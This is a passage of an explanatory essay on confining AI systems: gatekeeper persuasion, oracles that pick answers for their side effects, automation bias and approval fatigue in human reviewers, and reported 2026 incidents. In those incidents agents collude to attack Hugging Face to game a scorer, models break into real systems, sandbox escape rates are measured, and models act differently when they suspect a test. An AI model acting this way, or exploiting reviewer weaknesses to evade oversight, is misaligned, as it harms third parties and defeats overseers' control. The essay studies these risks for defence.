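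AI can still influence what people do if it uses a suitable approach. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI that explained what donations achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. But giving away a few pence is easy, legal and generally admired, unlike releasing a dangerous AI.

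How much this difference protects a box depends on its rules. If the rule is never to connect the machine to a network, the AI has to persuade someone to do something they know is forbidden. But if the rule is to approve an answer once it seems safe, the AI only has to change an opinion, and the person who approves the answer breaks no rule. The chemist works mostly under the second kind of rule because her job is to judge answers, so the opinion experiments are more relevant to her than to a guard.

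The persuasive effect fades over months, but that offers little protection if the intermediary can act at once. A compulsory delay before any important step would help more, although over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

As with attacks on software, repeated attempts help the AI much less if people react to the failures. Suppose the AI had a 1 percent chance of talking its way out in each conversation. If gatekeepers reported half of the failed attempts and the operators shut the AI down after the first report, its chance of ever succeeding would be only about 2 percent. Since people readily notice open persuasion, requiring gatekeepers to report it may contain the AI better than choosing gatekeepers with strong wills.

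### Whether more gatekeepers help

Yudkowsky's rules allow only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends. In online discussions of the games, some people objected that no competent security team would work this way. They argued that a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince than one person, so releasing the AI should require several people to agree. Others replied that each new person is another target, and that a larger team would probably include someone easier to persuade than the best available individual. They added that anyone the AI had already persuaded could help persuade the others.

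Much of this disagreement is about who has the power to act. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of five gatekeepers, and their decisions are independent. If any one of them can release it, its chance of getting out is 41 percent. If at least three have to agree, the chance is 0.9 percent, and if all five have to agree, it is one in 100,000. Compared with a single gatekeeper, five make release more likely under the first rule and less likely under the other two.

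But the decisions would not be independent, because the gatekeepers would read the same arguments, probably have similar training and talk to each other. If there were a 2 percent chance that the AI had an argument that would convince all five, the chance of a unanimous mistake would be at least that high, about 2,000 times the figure for independent decisions. Five people with different backgrounds who record their decisions separately are therefore safer than five close colleagues who decide together.

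*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an experiment on eating habits, gives a little evidence about how one person's reaction to persuasion affects another's. An AI tried to persuade people while a second AI played a companion who was also being persuaded. When the session began with an icebreaker, people changed their attitudes by 0.625 points more if the companion gave in than if it held out. Compared with having no companion, a companion that held out reduced the change by 0.358 points, while one that gave in increased it by about 0.27 points, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that one openly skeptical colleague can protect others, but the companion was software and the participants were not guarding anything.

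Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee of gatekeepers, some of whom might talk to the AI in secret. A series of such games, with published transcripts and a comparison group, would test this dispute much better than any number of more games with one gatekeeper.

### Answers chosen for their side effects

An AI could also use the chemist to affect the world without persuading her of anything false or getting her to break a rule. Suppose she asks for an electrolyte that is cheap, stable and hard to ignite, and eight recipes meet these requirements. The oracle gives her one. She tests it, finds that it meets all three, and sends it to the factory without knowing why the oracle chose it over the other seven.

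If the oracle's goal were to have people keep consulting it, it might choose the recipe whose production needed constant adjustments that only the oracle could calculate. After a few years, the factory might be unable to run without it, which is one way people could become as dependent as Armstrong feared. In his companion paper, Armstrong also warns of brilliant technology with harmful features that nobody can detect, and observes that even an oracle limited to a few fixed answers could steer human development by choosing among them.

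If each of ten questions has eight acceptable answers, the oracle can choose among more than a billion combinations, all of which would satisfy the chemist. Most might make no important difference outside the laboratory, but the chemist's requirements rule out only the bad outcomes she thought to mention.

The role-plays cannot provide any evidence about this problem. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape. He excluded such cases because he wanted to test whether an AI could change someone's mind. One variant he proposed would let the AI win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse gift," with a third person as judge.

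Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, warn that an oracle could carry out intricate plans without its user's knowledge by giving answers that are difficult to verify. They acknowledge that such arguments are highly schematic and do not depend on any particular technology. The persuasion experiments do not make the argument more concrete, because they measured what people came to believe or give, whereas the chemist's beliefs about her electrolyte are correct.

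Training her to resist manipulation would not help here, because nobody is manipulating her. A second chemist would help only by knowing or asking something that the first did not. She could try to check each answer's wider consequences as well as its stated properties, but reviewers make mistakes even without being manipulated. Some proposed oracle designs instead try to make the AI's objective independent of what happens after it answers.

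Choosing an answer for its side effects would also be harder for a bounded AI than making an argument, because it would have to predict what the chemist, the factory and its customers will do, perhaps years ahead. In a conversation, the AI sees the chemist's reaction within minutes and can try something else. The effects of a new electrolyte may take years to appear, and an oracle in a box might never learn what they were.

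## The human intermediary as a checker

Even a chemist whom no argument could sway might fail to stop a harmful answer. She might be tired and miss a flaw she would normally notice, or she might lack the facts she needs to recognize it. She might also recognize it and object, but her employer might send the recipe to the factory anyway. Paying closer attention would help only if she could recognize the flaw and had the power to stop the recipe from being used.

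### Flaws that a reviewer could have caught

People who work with automated advice tend to rely on it too much and discount signs that it is wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*. They may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Researchers first described the bias in aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

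*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one of the largest effects, from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

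*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a milder effect among radiologists in training. They chose the right course of action in 84.0 percent of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and in 67.3 percent when it was wrong. The most advanced trainees did about equally well either way.

People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent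 for the other half. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 23 points. The effect of reading the bad advice was probably larger, because only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The comparison group in this trial had good advice, so the result does not show how the physicians would have done with no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included that comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who could not. The difference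 was not statistically significant, and the assistant helped overall, raising the share of cases in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. Still, doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion, which weakens the case for relying on people to catch an AI's errors.

Some experiments have found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched from a wrong judgment to a correct one 29 times and from a correct judgment to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 9.0 percent of cases among the general public and 3.9 percent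 among cadets at the U.S. Military Academy.

These low rates are consistent with the mammogram results. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI gave good advice. In both experiments, participants also had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which makes people less likely to defer to it.

No patient's care depended on the answers in these medical experiments, and doctors may be more careful when it does. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. It found no systematic difference, so the physicians do not seem to have simply copied the AI's conclusions. But the comparison cannot show how many of the AI's errors the physicians would have caught.

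People also let errors through because correcting them takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures and let more errors through than those who didn't have to. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

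### Approval fatigue

Many programmers now review an AI's decisions dozens of times a day. A coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who approve request after request stop paying close attention to them.

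A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, though they may reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

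Anthropic had a commercial interest in the test's result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. This might explain why they caught so little overall, but it does not easily explain why they got worse during a session. Unless the people with long sessions were less careful from the start, the repeated requests probably made them less attentive.

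A control scheme that requires the chemist to approve every small step could therefore make her worse at catching the one that matters. She can check more effectively if she reads three important answers a day.

### Flaws that a reviewer could not have recognized

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants corrected 82 percent of the figures that contained a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77 percent of those that came from the wrong part of the table. They corrected only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, so participants could in principle have caught these errors. A reviewer who needs a fact that nobody has discovered yet is in a much worse position.

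Yudkowsky argues that this will be true of anyone who reviews an AI plan powerful enough to matter. He made the argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that he cofounded.) It concerns "pivotal acts", actions large enough to save the world from dangerous AI, and it has several steps:

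- People need the AI's plan because it draws on knowledge that they lack. At the very least, the AI knows that these particular actions would produce the result they want.
- The plan takes effect in the real world, which nobody fully understands.
- People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.
- If they could work it out, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that domain, and it could not have produced a pivotal plan.

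Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". If an AI is strongly uncontainable, reviewers could study its entire plan and still not see why it would work.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks the claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A reviewer can likewise verify a fact they did not know until someone pointed it out.

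Christiano also doubts that safety depends on a single decisive act. He expects AI systems to reduce the danger in many ways, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating risks convincingly. If he is right, people would check many smaller results instead of one enormous plan.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with Christiano about how easy checking is. Wentworth believes that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find avoidable flaws he had not known to look for. Buyers do not notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate safety research to AI to have the same problem. Checking can be hard even after a failure. If a product needs 100 workers to do their parts correctly and it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether their own part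 was to blame.

Some replies to Wentworth defended delegation. One commenter pointed out that a buyer needs only a refrigerator worth its price, not the best possible one, and that civilization depends on people using things they could not have made themselves. Another observed that a good reviewer can reject anything too confusing to follow. The dangerous outputs are then those that a reviewer has misunderstood but feels sure about.

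Much of this dispute comes from treating two kinds of checking as one. The chemist can test whether an electrolyte is stable without knowing how the oracle produced it. No single test can establish that it has no seriously harmful effects, because she would have to consider every effect it might have. Christiano's claim is much stronger for the stability test than for the search for harmful effects.

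Even well-defined results vary in how hard they are to check. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on weakened AES, for example, took longer to check than to find.

Yudkowsky's claim doesn't hold for everything a bounded AI might do. Much useful research consists of well-defined questions whose answers people can test, and an AI can be valuable without saving the world in one step. But he is right that a successful test provides little evidence about effects nobody tested for.

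### Reviewers who cannot refuse

A reviewer may also understand the problem but have no power to act on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and divides them into three groups. Some forbid decisions that an algorithm makes entirely on its own. Others emphasize that officials may overrule the algorithm. A third group requires the human contribution to be "meaningful".

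Green found two main flaws in the policies. People are generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies require, and requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can comply with a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp the results. A right to overrule the algorithm helps only if officials can tell when it is wrong, and Green found that their biases persist even after training. When something goes wrong, frontline staff may take the blame for a system they had little power to change.

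A reviewer's power also depends on working conditions. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns that companies will reduce reviewers' power whenever they can. It also argues that review moves the burden from the company to scattered individuals who have little influence over whether the company uses the technology at all.

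Suppose the chemist notices 80 percent of harmful recipes, but her managers overrule half of her objections. The laboratory then stops 40 percent of harmful recipes. Training her to notice 90 percent would raise this to 45 percent, while letting her veto recipes would raise it to 80 percent without any training. But a veto helps only if she notices the problem. For example, 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, although they could have refused it with one click.

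Green proposes putting more responsibility on institutions. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that people could oversee it as the agency proposed. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. By the same standard, a laboratory would have to test how many bad answers its chemist catches before relying on her to catch them.

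Policymakers still tend to rely on individual reviewers. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in U.S. public-sector AI policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to new state laws. Some of the state laws also call for impact assessments and oversight by agencies, which are closer to what Green wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. This supports Green's view that a policy should specify the conditions of review as well as require it.

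### What a chain of reviewers can catch

Adding reviewers is an obvious response to human error. Suppose three people check each answer, each misses 20 percent of the bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. The share of bad answers that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

Now suppose that 10 percent of bad answers contain a flaw that none of the reviewers could recognize. They miss all of those and 0.8 percent of the rest, so the total is

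0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.107, or 10.7 percent

| Independent reviewers | Missed if they can recognize every flaw | Missed if 10% are unrecognizable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.03% |

When there are flaws that reviewers cannot recognize, the third reviewer still helps a little, but the fourth and fifth are nearly useless. No number of similar reviewers could bring the total below 10 percent, because they share the same blind spots. Only a reviewer who knows something the others do not could lower it further.

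The calculation also depends on each reviewer being fairly good. If three reviewers each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, about 64 percent of those commands would get past all three, even if the reviewers' mistakes were independent.

Human and automated checkers' mistakes probably would not be independent. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. If the mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16. Adding a person to the automated check would have cut the share of missed commands only from 11.0 to 10.4 percent. The exact overlap is uncertain because six is a small number, but the result fits Cusacovich and colleagues' finding that doctors often made the same mistakes as the AI.

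The 10 percent figure in the example also depends on bad answers arising by accident. If an AI wanted a bad answer to pass and could predict what its reviewers knew, they might fail to recognize a much larger share of its bad answers. A bounded AI that knows little about its reviewers would find it harder to get bad answers past them.

### When human checking works

Designers cannot do any of these calculations without knowing how often their reviewers miss errors. They can measure this most directly by planting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. A few tests are not enough, because a reviewer who misses 10 percent of errors still has about a 4 percent chance of catching 30 planted errors in a row. To be equally confident that she misses less than 1 percent, the laboratory would need her to catch more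 than 300 in a row.

Planted errors test only for flaws that the people planting them have thought of, so a perfect score does not rule out the 10 percent of flaws that nobody in the laboratory could recognize. Planted errors are still useful for detecting fatigue, especially if the laboratory compares results from the beginning and end of a shift.

Reviewers should reach their own conclusions before they see each other's and, where possible, before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that look for software flaws, mentions earlier research showing that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide first. The chemist cannot do this when she asks for a recipe she could not have invented, but she can write down in advance which properties would make her reject it. Agreement among reviewers is a poor test of accuracy if they all saw the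 same suggestion, which, as Beck and colleagues point out, may have influenced them all.

Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 72 physicians. As in the 2025 trial, the AI's advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a rating and a colored traffic light for each piece of advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians were partly relying on other AI systems to judge when to be suspicious.

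People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Asking the AI to explain itself does not reliably prevent this, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

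Legal documents can meet this condition. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review requests for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The assistant supported its answers with citations. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24 to 34 percent faster than those who worked alone.

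The chemist's laboratory could accept only recipes that use familiar ingredients and well-understood reactions and that come with a separate test for each claim. A machine-checked proof is a stricter check, but it works only for claims that people can state mathematically. Both approaches exclude many of the answers that people would find hardest to produce themselves, and those answers are the main reason to consult a powerful oracle.

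## Would a system use a loophole it found?

An AI that finds a flaw in its box might use it, report it or ignore it. We can learn little about which it would do from the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026, because researchers had asked that model to look for them. Premise 4 is that a confined AI would use what it found without being asked to.

### Goals that favor getting out

The usual argument for premise 4 is that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more with extra computing power and information, and it can achieve nothing once somebody switches it off. Suppose the battery laboratory's oracle aims to answer as many questions correctly as it can. It isn't hostile to the chemist, but it could answer more questions with a data center than with one computer, and it could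 keep answering them if she were unable to shut it down.

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a precise example. AIXI takes whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the reward and use it to train the agent. But Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by permanently taking control of the reward signal. AIXI would be working as defined if it did this, because it is defined to maximize a number, regardless of what its creators want.

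### Tasks that end

AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, always seeks more reward, but a bounded AI that developers train on short tasks may not. If training rewarded the oracle only for the accuracy of its current answer, it has nothing more to gain once it has named an electrolyte that passes the chemist's tests, so it may have no use for a data center next week.

Breaking out may also be a bad bet during the task. Suppose a system has a chance s of finishing its task within the rules, and a chance t of finishing it if it breaks them. If it breaks them, there is also a chance d that somebody notices and cancels the result. A system that cared only about finishing would break the rules if

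t(1 − d) > s

With s = 0.9, t = 0.99 and d = 0.2, the left side is about 0.79, so the system does better by staying within the rules. But if the task is impossible within the rules, s is zero, and even a tiny chance of using the loophole undetected is better than no chance of success. In that case, only a system that gave some weight to the rules themselves would not use the loophole.

Premise 4 can be true even of a system with modest goals and no interest in freedom, because it might break a boundary just to finish its task. The Super Mario player that Babcock and colleagues imagined would do this, and real systems did it in 2026.

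### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents acted as they did.

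The separation between agents failed because they all used the same internal software service, which nobody had designed to keep its users apart. The test was also faulty. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the permitted way, so s was zero for those tasks. The first agents to look for a way to cheat usually had such tasks.

The agents soon worked out the correct final answers without doing the tasks. But they expected a second check, in which a scoring program would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked, but OpenAI was not running this second check.

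METR had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 cases, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly in 66. Credentials and infrastructure are the kinds of resources that instrumental convergence predicts agents will seek, although these agents wanted them only to get a passing score.

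A wish to finish their own tasks explains only part of the agents' behavior. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help the other agents. Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose, but METR also found a general inclination to help fellow agents. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included some collaboration.

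The agents understood the rules. They often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. The agents did observe a few limits. When one proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

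These conclusions about motive are provisional. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that these AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so they may have made the attackers' motives look better than they were. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

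### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. An outside company had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They also did not specify which systems were off limits.

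Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as some of the models had repeatedly written. It withdrew this explanation in September, after a longer investigation. It now attributes the incidents to the models' recklessness (a willingness to do harm in order to complete a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets them continue).

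Most of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers changed the evidence available to the model and restarted it from points partway through the incident. With clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. The model's statements about a simulation therefore look more like an excuse for continuing than the reason it continued.

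The other three cases differ in ways that matter for premise 4:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. In reruns, further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a note from an operator about authorization stopped every attack.
- An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. This was partly luck, because it stopped in only about 5.5 percent of reruns from the same point.
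- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of reach and tried to abandon the task. Another configuration error kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and it also broke into an unrelated organization's machine.

Anthropic found no sign in any of the cases that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The company was judging its own models, and "reckless" is a less damaging verdict than "hostile", but it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. This behavior can occur without a misconfigured connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

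The motive made little difference to the organizations whose systems the models entered, but it matters more to people who run a box because it affects what they can do about the danger. A system that breaks out only to finish its task has no reason to break out if it can finish by permitted means. Operators can therefore check that tasks are possible, say clearly what is off limits and provide a working way to give up, though none of this would help against a system whose goal was to escape.

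### How often different models cross a boundary

Anthropic later recreated these situations in simulations. In one, a model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted systems, and researchers counted how often it did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model could not finish ordinary programming work without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

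| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Greater ability did not make models more likely to cross the boundary. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the six, never tried to leave the sandbox in the sandbox test. But it did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. The sandbox result also calls for caution, because Anthropic reported in September that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. The company rated the incident as low severity.

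Training seems to explain much of the difference between models. Anthropic suspects that the main cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to get high scores in ways its developers did not intend. When Anthropic tested a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, eight ordinary Claude models never carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs.

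Training can also reduce the tendency. Anthropic developed training exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and it now considers the omission a mistake. These results are evidence against the idea that any capable system will try to get out, but they also show that an ordinary product decision can make a system more likely to try.

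By November, the rates had fallen further, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. If the scenarios were independent, Mythos 5 would have a better than even chance of crossing the boundary within two scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 would need about 22.

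That is a large improvement, but a busy service could encounter 22 such situations quickly if they were common, though they are probably rare in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it flagged the kind of action it was worried about in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses, and found that these actions were aimed at completing the user's task. At a million responses a day, a rate just below 0.01 percent would still mean almost 100 such actions daily.

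### Models that suspect a test

All of these rates come from tests, and they predict behavior elsewhere only if a model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. Anthropic looks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, both in its internal activity and in what it writes. In 43 percent of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this suspicion changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

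How often a model suspects a test could greatly change what its measured crossing rate implies. Suppose a model suspects a test in 43 percent of scenarios and never crosses the boundary in those. An overall crossing rate of 3.1 percent would then imply a rate of about 5.4 percent in the remaining scenarios. If the model suspected a test in 95 percent of scenarios, the same overall rate would imply a rate of 62 percent in the rest. The 43 percent figure and the 3.1 percent sandbox figure come from different sets of tests, so they can't simply be combined.

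Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. In the simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had written that part of the situation was fake. They were right, so these tests may overstate how often the models would harm real people. Models may be more careful when they think someone is grading their conduct but less careful when they think nobody can get hurt.

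However, it is not very reassuring if a model does harm only in what appears to be a simulation. While attacking real systems, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Much of a model's training happens in simulated environments, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

### Building a system that is not looking for a way out

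If premise 4 were false for a particular AI, undiscovered flaws in its box would matter much less. Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle is that people should not build a system that tries to defeat their precautions and then rely on stopping it. He thinks the first line of defense should be an AI that does not want to cause harm, though a box may still be a sensible backup.

Yudkowsky proposes an omnipotence test, which asks whether an AI would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its designers are relying on weaknesses that may disappear as it learns or as they improve it. He deliberately ignores that every real AI is bounded. He compares an AI that fails the test to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. Engineers would fix the software even if they never expected the planets to line up, because it shouldn't be able to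 crash at all.

An oracle that aims for the highest possible rating from the chemist fails the test, because with unlimited power it would take control of the ratings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to fail too, because when they gained only a little more power than their operators intended, they used it to try to manipulate their scores.

The test is very demanding. A route planner that minimized one driver's travel time would also fail it, since with unlimited power it would clear everyone else off the road. Route planners are safe to use because they only suggest routes. Yudkowsky answers that designers should not trust their own judgment about which limits will hold, and premise 1 gives some reason to agree with him about powerful systems. But for a weak system in a narrow domain, a reliable limit may be enough, and requiring the test would rule out many useful tools.

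### Systems that do not model people closely

Another proposal is to build an AI that understands materials or machines well but has only a crude model of people. Yudkowsky calls one version a "behaviorist genie". An oracle can't talk the chemist into something without predicting how she will react, or choose a recipe for its effects on the factory without predicting what many people will do. An oracle that predicts people poorly would have trouble doing either deliberately, even if its goals were bad.

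A poor understanding of human psychology would do little to stop a system from using a software flaw. In the transcripts METR studied, the agents that discussed falsifying their records always gave fooling the automated scoring program as their reason. They very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. A system that understood people poorly might have done most of the same things.

Knowing little about people could even remove one reason for an AI to hold back. The operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 because the model could understand that somebody had the authority to forbid the attack. An AI with only a crude understanding of people might not grasp this, or recognize when its actions would hurt someone.

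It is also unclear how to build such a system from a language model, which learns a great deal about people from human writing. The battery laboratory could instead train a narrow system on chemical structures and measurements. But the laboratory could not ask that system questions in ordinary language or get answers that depended on knowledge outside chemistry.

### Checking what a system would do

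Both defenses depend on a property that nobody can yet confirm. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly its models could behave. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic has since added such tests, but the next incident may depend on a different combination of conditions that nobody has thought of. Test designers, like box designers, have to list the situations that matter.

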